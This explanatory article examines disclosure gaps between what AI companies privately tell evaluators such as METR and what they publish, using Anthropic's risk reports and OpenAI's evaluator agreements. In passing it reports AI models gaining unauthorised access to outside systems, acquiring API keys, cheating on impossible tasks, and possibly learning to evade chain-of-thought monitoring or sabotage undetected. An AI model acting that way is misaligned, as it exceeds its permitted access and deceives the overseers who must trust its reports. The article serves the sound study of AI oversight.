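# Do AI companies tell outside evaluators and the public the same things about safety?

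## Who is told what about an AI model's risks

Companies that build advanced AI models tell some audiences more than others about the models' risks. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers might lose control of their systems, published its judgment that the model was probably not hiding its abilities during tests. METR had also privately sent OpenAI a list of questions. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made it more confident that its test results were not misleading. The public version of the evaluation left out some of the detail and exact wording of that exchange. Lucas Sato, of METR's technical staff, later listed the omissions and wrote that none of them affected the conclusions.

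That case is mild and probably typical. METR is an *external evaluator*, an organisation outside the company that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. OpenAI's answers were part of a *private briefing*, which is any safety information a company confidentially gives to a limited audience, whether through documents, answers, interviews or access to data. The main public documents are the *system card*, which a company publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards, and the *risk report*, a written argument about how much catastrophic risk the company's models pose. There is a *disclosure gap* when a company says one thing privately and publishes something different on the same matter. There is little doubt that such gaps exist, but it is much harder to establish whether the differences tend to go in one direction and whether anyone outside the companies could tell.

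### The audiences

The public gets system cards, risk reports, blog posts and what journalists uncover. Companies control most of this, including the parts about outsiders' work. *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) collects questionnaires that companies filled in for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In it, OpenAI said that its system cards include excerpts agreed with the evaluator, and that OpenAI has "the final say" on their content. It also said that it shows evaluators any summary of their findings before release.

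External evaluators get access to the model itself, earlier than customers do and with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving them early versions of models, versions with fewer safety mitigations, selected internal test results and, for several organisations, the chain of thought (the text a model produces as it works through a problem). Increasingly, evaluators also get information that testing the model would not reveal. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied written answers to a questionnaire, unpublished benchmark scores and accounts of incidents inside the company. Anthropic has shared even more in writing. For its February 2026 risk report, it gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated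 R&D" section*.

Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, receive similar access to models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the American institute tested o3's cyber and biological capabilities, while the British one also tested its chemical capabilities and autonomy and saw an early version of its safeguards. Seeing an early version is not always enough to judge the final safeguards. In April 2026 the British institute found a serious flaw in the safeguards of GPT-5.5. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But the institute could not properly test the final configuration, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported, so it had to rely on OpenAI's word that the fix worked, as the public did.

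Regulators can demand information where a statute or a court allows it, and some laws now require companies to report to officials as well as to the public. Officials may later describe the risks very differently from a system card. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said a July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, but they give a rough idea of how many incidents a regulator may count that a company would not have put in one list.

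Companies tell investors about risk in offering documents and, while still private, in confidential meetings. Investors mostly want to know what could cost money, so a company may describe the same incident as a research finding in a system card and as a liability in an investor document.

### The terms evaluators sign

Evaluators who work on unreleased models sign non-disclosure agreements. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 require the evaluator to submit any publication for written approval. "Confidential Information" there covers OpenAI's business and technology, the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement itself. One excerpt ends confidentiality after two years for information that is not a trade secret, and exempts results from any version of the technology that OpenAI has made generally available. An evaluator can therefore publish results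 from the released version of GPT-5 mostly without restriction, but needs OpenAI's consent to publish results from tests done before launch.

A *publication review* is a company's contractual right to read an evaluator's report before release and to remove confidential material or block the report. The terms of these reviews changed considerably in autumn 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that on 15 October Anthropic gave six METR staff access to its systems roughly comparable to that of its own risk assessors. METR is the only evaluator on the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier scheme. Evaluators on the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase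 of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of the four evaluators described their conditions in some detail, Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo in an announcement quoted at length in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Arrangement | Approval before publication | What the company can keep out | What the evaluator may say about removals |
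|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, 2025 | Required, in writing | Anything confidential, including results from unreleased models | The excerpts grant no specific right |
| Anthropic with METR, as reported by CNA and UA.News | Not required | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged matter and some architecture details | What kind of matter is missing, and whether METR thinks the removal justified |
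| OpenAI with Transluce | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI reads the report first | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |
| OpenAI with Apollo Research, as quoted by thezvi | OpenAI may request redactions | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

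The last column matters most for outsiders. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for an evaluator's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. An evaluator with that right can publish a *redaction statement*, a sentence on whether anything important to its conclusions is missing, without revealing what is missing.

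### Four kinds of gap

Disclosure gaps come in four kinds, which differ in how serious they are and in how easily an outsider could spot them.

An **omission** is information that appears in the private account but not in the public one. For example, METR read a version of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that included five passages missing from the public version.

A **contradiction** is a pair of statements that cannot both be true. A company would contradict itself if it told an evaluator that it had trained a model on the model's chain of thought but told the public that it had not.

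Softer wording makes the same fact seem less serious. For example, a company might tell an evaluator that a safeguard failed in testing, but write in the system card that there are "opportunities to strengthen" it.

A **delay** means that the public learns the same thing later. Filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons were off for many contractor conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, and Anthropic disclosed this on 14 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This is a disclosure gap only if somebody outside the company heard earlier. If nobody did, Anthropic told everyone late, which is a different failing and may be worse.

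Gaps are *systematic* when most of them run in one direction, such as by making the public account more favourable than the private one. A single gap cannot show this, and not every gap favours the company. OpenAI's private answers about GPT-5 raised METR's confidence, so publishing them in full might well have made the public account more reassuring. A fair test would collect gaps regardless of their direction and count how many favour the company. If both directions were equally likely, nine or more out of ten gaps would favour the company about 1% of the time (11 chances in 1,024), so such a result would be hard to attribute to chance.

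The known cases in which AI companies' private and public accounts differ are a biased sample. Journalists and former employees expose cases in which the private account was worse, while reassuring memos rarely leak. Public accounts will therefore look more favourable than private ones in the known cases, even if this isn't true of the full set. A real pattern across all cases still wouldn't prove intent, because a security team that regularly removes incident details from reports for good reasons will also make the public record more favourable.

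### Agreement is not truth

If someone compared what a company tells outside evaluators with what it tells the public and found no difference, that would establish only *consistency*. The accounts might still lack *completeness*, if both leave out something *material*, meaning important enough to change a reasonable reader's conclusion. They might also be false.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a company and an outside evaluator can agree about a model on very weak evidence. METR measures a model's "time horizon", roughly the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its estimate was about 11 hours if it counted the model's cheating attempts as failures, about 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement, so even if OpenAI and METR published the same figure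 everywhere, readers would still not know how capable the model was. METR's view of the model's character was also uncertain. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught misbehaviour and that OpenAI had shared the incidents. But it warned that if future models show less misbehaviour, they may have learned to evade the monitoring, and that an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot rule this out. If they had, the company would be wrong, the evaluator would repeat the error in good faith, and the public and private accounts would still match.

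The completeness of a company's disclosures should be judged against what the company knows, and evaluators do not see all of that either. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that under OpenAI's November 2026 arrangements, Apollo may speak freely only with pre-approved employees. If other employees approach Apollo's staff, the staff must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. None of the four evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that evaluators can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. Comparing what a company tells evaluators with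 what it publishes therefore cannot reveal information withheld from both.

A *redaction* is a passage removed from the public version of a document, whether or not the removal is marked. A black bar omits information but contradicts nothing, and readers know to be careful at that spot. An unmarked cut is more troublesome because readers assume the remaining text is complete. If the missing passage qualified the rest, the remaining text can mislead without containing a false sentence.

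### Reasons for withholding

There is broad agreement that companies need not publish everything they tell evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding information: some would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Companies also have to protect the privacy of customers and employees and the security of their own systems, since a full account of a weak safeguard could show people how to defeat it. METR accepts much of this. In its note on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said it was "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental disclosure of intellectual property, and argued that confidentiality is useful because it lets companies share technical details they would otherwise keep to themselves.

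The suspect reasons for withholding a passage are familiar from other industries: avoiding embarrassment or a lawsuit, protecting a funding round, and keeping regulators calm. A rough way to distinguish them from legitimate reasons is to ask whether the company would still withhold the passage if the finding were favourable. Apollo's agreement includes something like this test, since it rules out redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable.

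A single fact can be both a real trade secret and material to safety. Model architecture, the internal design of a model, is the clearest example. Anthropic bars its staff from sharing architectures with METR because it considers the risk of leaks high, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. The same article describes three OpenAI safety researchers who had warned inside the company that new architectures could make models harder to understand or control. If they are right, the best-protected category of information includes some of what an evaluator most needs. OpenAI's grounds for withholding information from Apollo are technical infeasibility, security risks and the protection of intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*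 (2026). These grounds are reasonable but leave room for judgment, and an outsider has little means of checking whether they justify a given refusal.

### Why the people who know seldom say

METR tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release, and some people began to call it an auditor. In a statement on the Alignment Forum, METR said that nobody should consider it to have "audited" either model. It did all the work under non-disclosure agreements, and it had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected its findings to affect release decisions. Its access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks), and it never had the version that OpenAI launched. METR called these engagements informal pilots or research collaborations.

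Access had improved a great deal by June 2026, but the legal position with OpenAI had changed less. METR reported an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation only for confidentiality and intellectual property, and said it had changed no conclusion or tone as a result of the review. OpenAI could still legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

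METR's description of its internal practices, dated February 2026, also sets out six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed. Only the researchers directly involved in evaluating an unreleased model know which developer made it and can see its outputs. They refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff learn that even confirming that METR lacks access to something can give information away, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses. Under the policy, staff should not use non-public information to comment on AI companies, and should avoid sweeping statements about them except in official communications. These rules are sensible for an organisation that several rival companies trust with their secrets, but they also mean that a METR researcher who notices a mismatch between a private answer and a system card cannot just post about it.

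METR accepts no funding from AI companies, although it uses large amounts of free model access from them, and Transluce is taking no payment for its OpenAI pilot. Both still depend on the companies for access, which the companies can decline to renew.

Employees could make the comparison too, but they have more to lose. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed the three researchers who had raised the concerns about architectures. One of them, Tomek Korbak, recalled being told of a "breach of trust" over contact with a third party through unsanctioned channels. OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. The Hindustan Times article reports that they dispute this account. Whichever account is right, other employees now have a reason to hesitate before talking to an evaluator. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board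 will receive Transluce's unredacted findings and could compare them with the public version, but the committee belongs to the organisation under review.

This question is hard to answer mainly because nearly everyone able to compare the private account with the public one has agreed not to publish the comparison. Outsiders have to rely on redaction statements, court filings, leaks, and the occasional note that something is missing. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI allows notes of this last kind. Apollo's staff may not publish what an OpenAI employee tells them unless they can establish it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to an Apollo statement quoted by thezvi.

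## Anthropic's risk reports in full and in public

Anthropic's risk reports allow the most direct comparison so far between an AI company's private and public accounts. Anthropic gives METR a full report and publishes a version with some passages removed. METR then publishes a review, which includes its opinion of the removals. In the first round, in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for duties that might later arise under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules on which safeguards its models need as they become more capable. METR's *Updates* lists four more reviews of Anthropic's reports by 5 November 2026.

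"Sabotage" here means harmful action that a model takes on its own and that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might plant a weakness in code or corrupt its successors' training data. In the pilot report, Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR agreed that the risk was low, based partly on evidence that the public cannot see.

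### Four tests for a redaction

Anthropic gave METR the pilot report both with and without redactions and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines what kind of material Anthropic removed, how much it removed, and whether METR agrees with the company's publicly stated reasons. It also considers whether the redactions reasonably balance Anthropic's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency, and whether anything removed bears on METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

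METR found the redactions fairly limited in scope. Anthropic had removed technical details of how it filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and how its internal research was going. METR agreed that Anthropic's two usual reasons for redaction, misuse and commercial sensitivity, applied to these passages. It thought that, on balance, publishing any of them would have done little for transparency or safety, or would have done harm. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred, so readers know that the unmarked text matches the private version.

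The materiality test covers only removals that bear on METR's disagreements, so a removal could pass even if METR's agreement depended on the hidden passage, which most readers would want to know. METR named two such removals anyway, though its wording of the test didn't require it to. One was an estimate of how much more "effective compute" Anthropic had used to train Opus 4 than an earlier model. (Effective compute is the amount of computation that would have produced the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms.) The other was details of how Opus 4.1 differs from Opus 4. METR relied on this information to accept that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than Claude Sonnet 3.7, and that the report's argument also covered Opus 4.1.

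METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the details but recommended a summary, and the final report disclosed that METR had received the estimate. The public has to trust METR on this point, even though METR could not directly verify the estimate and had to trust Anthropic.

The second round concerned the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, whose first version dates from 11 February 2026. It contains the five redactions mentioned earlier, each with its own footnote. Anthropic labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), one of these passages contains no intellectual property, though it is commercially sensitive. Anthropic attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR would have added "operational security" to the label. METR judged that disclosing any of the five would harm Anthropic without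 much improving the public's understanding of the risk, but it thought Anthropic could release some information from one passage with little harm to itself.

These objections are minor but worth raising, because METR can check a footnote about intellectual property against the missing passage, which a reader of the public report cannot do. METR also reported that the redacted information did not greatly influence its conclusions. The marked removals in the Opus 4.6 report were therefore small and mostly well labelled.

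### The correction on training pressure

Early in the 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to complete an *assurance checklist*, a list of assumptions about a model for the company to confirm or deny in writing. Several of the assumptions concerned the chain of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons. Developers read this text to catch a model pursuing something it should not, which is only useful if the text reflects what drives the model's behaviour. If training penalises a model for writing about deception, the model may stop writing about it without becoming more honest. METR therefore asked whether Anthropic's training had put this kind of pressure on the chain of thought, directly or indirectly.

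Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. METR asked for more detail on this and four other subjects, including the accuracy of Anthropic's monitoring and a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model. Anthropic then investigated the training pressure and found evidence that it might not have been negligible. It told METR and revised parts of the report. It later published information in the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card about how it had addressed such pressure in that model, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5.

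The correction affected the argument for one of the pilot report's main claims, that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed with the claim, but objected that a model might learn not to put misaligned goals into words at all, especially under training pressure of this kind. It called this a significant issue, its label for a disagreement that creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but does not affect the report's key conclusion. METR still considered serious hidden misalignment unlikely in Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

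Without METR's follow-up, Anthropic would probably have published the same mistaken view it had given METR, and the two accounts would have been consistent. A checklist that recorded only Anthropic's confirmation would have listed the error as fact. Nothing in METR's description suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead, since Anthropic found the problem itself and reported it. But its first answer was wrong in its own favour, and it looked more closely only when an outsider asked for details.

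Something similar happened in August 2026. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and publicly described three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed this on 9 September, along with a much wider search that found no further cases of similar severity. In both episodes, preparing a private briefing made the public account more accurate and less flattering.

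### Interviews with staff who had not seen the answers

METR also tried to verify the checklist answers without relying on whoever had written them. It asked permission to hold structured interviews with employees who had not seen their employer's answers. If the company had misrepresented something, an employee who knew the subject might give a different account. Anthropic posted an open call for knowledgeable volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR privately contact them and other employees to arrange one-to-one conversations.

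By the time METR published, it had interviewed one person. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that employee's beliefs and Anthropic's answers.

That is weak evidence. If one in five of the relevant employees knew something that contradicted the checklist, a single randomly chosen interview would miss it 80% of the time, while ten interviews would miss it only about 11% of the time. Volunteers are also not a random sample, since an employee with doubts might be more eager to come forward or more afraid to. METR had also asked Anthropic to make the completed checklist available to staff so that they could spot mistakes in it. This is a sensible check too, but it leaves fewer employees who can be interviewed without having seen the answers.

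METR asked separately whether anyone had blown the whistle over the risk report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report and that it had received no reports of failures to comply with its scaling policy on sabotage risks or mitigations.

### What METR learned in correspondence

METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report notes where Anthropic's private answers changed or informed METR's opinion, so outsiders can see some of what Anthropic told METR but left out of the report.

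The most striking case involves SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task unnoticed during ordinary work. The public report said Opus 4.6 was significantly better at this than earlier models when explicitly told to do it, and called the result concerning. Privately, Anthropic told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. The published result therefore probably made the model look more dangerous than it was. METR became slightly less worried about the model's skill at sabotage, but thought it slightly more likely that the report's other experiments had undetected problems.

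Another reply concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on large numbers of tasks ("environments") and is rewarded when it succeeds. Anthropic had scanned these environments for anything that rewarded seeking power. METR at first considered the inadequate public information about the scan a significant issue. Anthropic then sent further scan results and information about human review, and METR downgraded the issue to minor. But Anthropic also disclosed that the scan had failed to run for 4% of the environments. Its staff had done a basic check that these did not look more worrying than the rest, which removed much but not all of METR's uncertainty.

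METR's review contains at least four more items of this kind. The table shows how each piece of private information would affect a reader who had seen only the public report.

| Subject | What Anthropic told METR privately | Effect on the public picture |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage test | The experiments had faults, and the model probably scored lower than reported | Mixed: a less capable model, but less reliable testing |
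| Scan of training environments | More results and human checks, but the scan failed for 4% | Mixed |
| Similarity to Opus 4.5 | Details of the changes in scale and training | Worse: METR doubted that the older model's good behaviour says much about the newer one |
| Acquiring API keys (credentials for software services) | More detail on the model's tendency to do this, which has no clear source | Worse |
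| Fewer refusals to help with safety research | The cause of the change | Better: METR dropped an objection |
| Cheating on impossible tasks | The model generally does reason about its cheating in its chain of thought | Better: METR dropped an objection |

Two of the six items make the public picture worse, two make it better, and two do some of each. This split does not suggest a systematic gap in Anthropic's favour, but six items are far too few to rule one out. METR also did not choose them at random. It mainly recorded correspondence that affected one of its objections, and a reply that settles an objection is likely to be reassuring.

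The item about Opus 4.5 may be the most serious. Anthropic argued publicly that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous misaligned goals because its training and capabilities were similar enough to its predecessor's. METR thought the changes might be too large for this argument to be strongly reassuring, partly because of what Anthropic had told it privately. During Anthropic's review before publication, METR reworded this objection to reveal less about the changes. METR says the removed information was not essential to any of its major conclusions, and it classed the whole issue as minor. But this was the only redaction that resulted from the review, and the removed information weakened one of Anthropic's arguments.

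### Facts that never entered the report

METR applied its four tests to the redactions but not to the correspondence. It said in its March review that Anthropic had shared information that the report does not reflect, and that METR had not examined whether each omission was appropriate. The omissions included the faults in the sabotage test and the 4% of unscanned environments, and no black bar or footnote in Anthropic's report alerted readers to them.

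The main limit on METR's favourable opinion of the redactions is that a company could hide an awkward fact by leaving it out of the full report. The full and public versions would then match on that point, and the redactions would pass all four tests, however large the omission. Nothing indicates that Anthropic has done this on purpose, and it volunteered several of the awkward facts in its letters to METR. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) found the company's August 2026 report surprisingly candid and moderately encouraging, on the assumption that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

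An evaluator could reduce the problem by listing every relevant fact it received and giving an opinion on each one missing from the report. METR's notes on its correspondence are fairly close to such a list.

### The right to veto a review

Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing these reviews. It checked the 2025 review before publication under a non-disclosure agreement. METR wrote that it had an informal understanding with Anthropic that the purpose was to prevent leaks, not to approve conclusions about risk. Anthropic made no changes. In March 2026, Anthropic formally had the power to veto publication altogether, as well as to request redactions. METR said this was because the two organisations were still piloting the process, and that it aimed to limit publication review to redactions in future.

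A veto distorts the published record even if the company seldom uses it. Suppose an evaluator writes ten reviews, six favourable and four critical, and the company blocks two of the critical ones. The public then sees six favourable reviews out of eight, or 75%, when the true share is 60%, even if nothing in the eight is false. An evaluator may also soften a review in advance to avoid a fight, which would be harder to detect than a blocked review. METR reported that the review process did not lead it to change its conclusions or tone in 2025.

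The March terms did contain one safeguard. Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly, at any point in the process, that it was reviewing the report. If METR had announced a review that never appeared, outsiders could have noticed and asked why.

METR has also published criticism of Anthropic's reports. Anthropic's wider Risk Report of February 2026, a separate document from the one on Opus 4.6, argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR accepted the overall conclusion but found several of the supporting claims weak. It objected, for example, that Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees. These reviews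 show that some criticism is published, but outsiders cannot know whether harsher criticism would be.

Information can also be left out of the public record without any veto. An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems before publication, as a review is meant to encourage, but readers learned only how many issues the earlier draft had listed, not what most of them were.

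METR did better in 2026. When Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report in response to criticism, METR published its reviews of both versions and listed the two significant and six minor issues that the revision had removed. Anthropic had not yet released the revised report, so for a time METR was assessing a better argument than the one the public could read. METR (2026) said it expected the public version to resemble the revised report in content, if not in exact wording, and promised another review if any difference materially affected its opinions. In May, METR (2026) again published both an original and an updated review.

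### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its next Risk Report, which runs to 186 pages and covers February to July, on 14 August 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that two of the four risk ratings got worse, though neither rose above "low". The rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings went from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons because of the eleven-month lapse in its bioweapon filters.

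The Russian technology site iXBT described the failure in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). The biological filters did not run in about 133 million conversations on platforms where about 50,000 vetted contractors rated the models' answers. An internal setting meant only for Anthropic's own staff had turned off both blocking and logging, so none of this traffic reached a monitoring system, and Anthropic could find it only by going back to the raw transcripts. In April 2026 Anthropic also learned that several contractors had obtained a key to its models, including the powerful Mythos Preview, which went without the biological filters for about two weeks.

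Anthropic then used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search the conversations. The search flagged 1,197 suspicious transcripts, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams, but found no clear malicious use. It covered every conversation, but only 62 transcripts were read closely, so the finding depends heavily on how well the model could recognise malicious use. Anthropic concluded that other problems it does not know about were now more likely.

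Redaction tests could not have exposed this failure, because Anthropic did not discover the problem until April. The February report did not treat the contractor platforms as a source of risk, and its full and public versions presumably both matched what the company mistakenly believed at the time. The four months between discovery and publication are more open to question. Anthropic did eventually disclose the failure in a document it controlled, even though this damaged its reputation somewhat, which is evidence against the suspicion that its public reports contain only good news.

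SecureBio is the outside organisation best placed to examine the matter. It is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons but still needs Anthropic's approval to publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review.

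In an unusual step, Anthropic also gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to assess the August report's honesty against them. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* reported that the model's review described the report as mostly candid but listed three problems: one section was more reassuring than the full record justified, a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly, and the report left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it.

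A model reviewing its own developer is hardly an independent evaluator, and Anthropic chose what the model could read. Even so, Anthropic published a review that directly states that the public account omits something important and is too favourable in one place. METR's redaction tests did not cover this kind of omission, because an incident can be left out without leaving a trace in the text.

### Two reviews on different terms

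METR reviewed two sections of the August report under quite different conditions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic had engaged them before it announced its new terms for evaluators, so it still had its old veto and the right to redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing. The reviewers made some small changes after Anthropic commented, but none to their conclusions.

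If the incident that Mythos 5 had in mind was missing from the internal version too, this review could not have turned it up.

METR had far more information for its review of 5 November. Its staff had spent about eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, with access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal analyses and interviews with employees. METR published the main results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. At the same time, it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the same access and on a private version of the August report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated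 research.

METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and guessed that AI itself was much of the reason. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a wide range for METR's estimate of the speedup, from about 1.3 to 3 times.

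Of METR's findings about Anthropic, this one comes closest to showing that a public report was more favourable than the private evidence. It does not show that Anthropic told METR one thing and the public another, because METR was comparing the public report with its own reading of a large body of internal data, some of which Anthropic may have read differently. If the private version of the report also understated the acceleration, then Anthropic said the same thing to both audiences and either misjudged the evidence or interpreted it too cautiously. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

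Readers cannot settle this for themselves, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's publications. "We redacted a lot," McCandlish wrote in a statement quoted in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic did so because details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers accelerate too, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He described this as a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

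*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, includes a German translation of METR's summary of the redactions. The site is a weak source, but the passage is consistent with other accounts from METR, McCandlish and the news reports. According to the summary, METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR provided a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the hidden evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, so the public had to rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal.

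METR's four tests give a very different result here than in the first two rounds, though the redactions are now in METR's work instead of Anthropic's. The redactions are large in scope. Their justification seems reasonable, since a guide to faster AI development could do harm, but their balance is disputed. They are also material, because METR says they include some of the findings that most informed its view of the risk. In the 2025 and March 2026 reviews, METR had little protection against a veto and saw few redactions that mattered. By November it had much deeper access and freedom over its conclusions, but it could show readers much less of the evidence behind them.

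McCandlish said that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the following weeks, covering the speed of its progress and where it stood against its scaling policy. Readers could then compare Anthropic's public account with METR's, although both would draw on data that only the two organisations have seen.

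## One Anthropic staff survey, reported four ways

In early 2026 Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace a junior colleague. It described the answers in three public documents, and METR later received the survey questions and an account of how Anthropic had followed up. Outsiders can rarely trace one piece of safety evidence this closely.

Anthropic needed the survey because its automated tests had stopped being useful. Its scaling policy set a threshold, AI R&D-4, for models able to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. On one set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have ruled this out, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.61. On another task, using experimental tooling, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to make the code 300 times faster. According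 to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the judgment that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold therefore rested "primarily" on the survey.

Anthropic asked staff whether Opus 4.6 had a better than 50% chance of becoming a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements in tooling and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and manage long tasks). Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models, but this time Anthropic deliberately included infrastructure and maintenance staff. It acknowledged that heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, while other people may not know the model well enough to judge it.

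### From five positive answers to none

According to the system card, eleven people originally thought a replacement was unlikely within three months, three thought it likely, and two thought it already possible. Some of the five positive answers fitted poorly with the same people's other replies, such as doubts that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each either had been forecasting "an easier or different threshold" or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

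That account is fairly full, but Anthropic's summaries elsewhere in the same document are much shorter. In one, Anthropic gives the result as "0 of 16". In another, it writes that none of the 16 believed the model could do the job with current or near-future tooling, although it mentions in the next paragraph that some respondents thought the model already could, given sufficiently powerful tooling.

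A few days later, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 reproduced the "0 of 16" passage without the five original answers. But in that passage Anthropic also warned that the case for ruling out the threshold was "more tenuous than for any previous model" and that it was in a "gray zone", so it wasn't presenting the survey as decisive.

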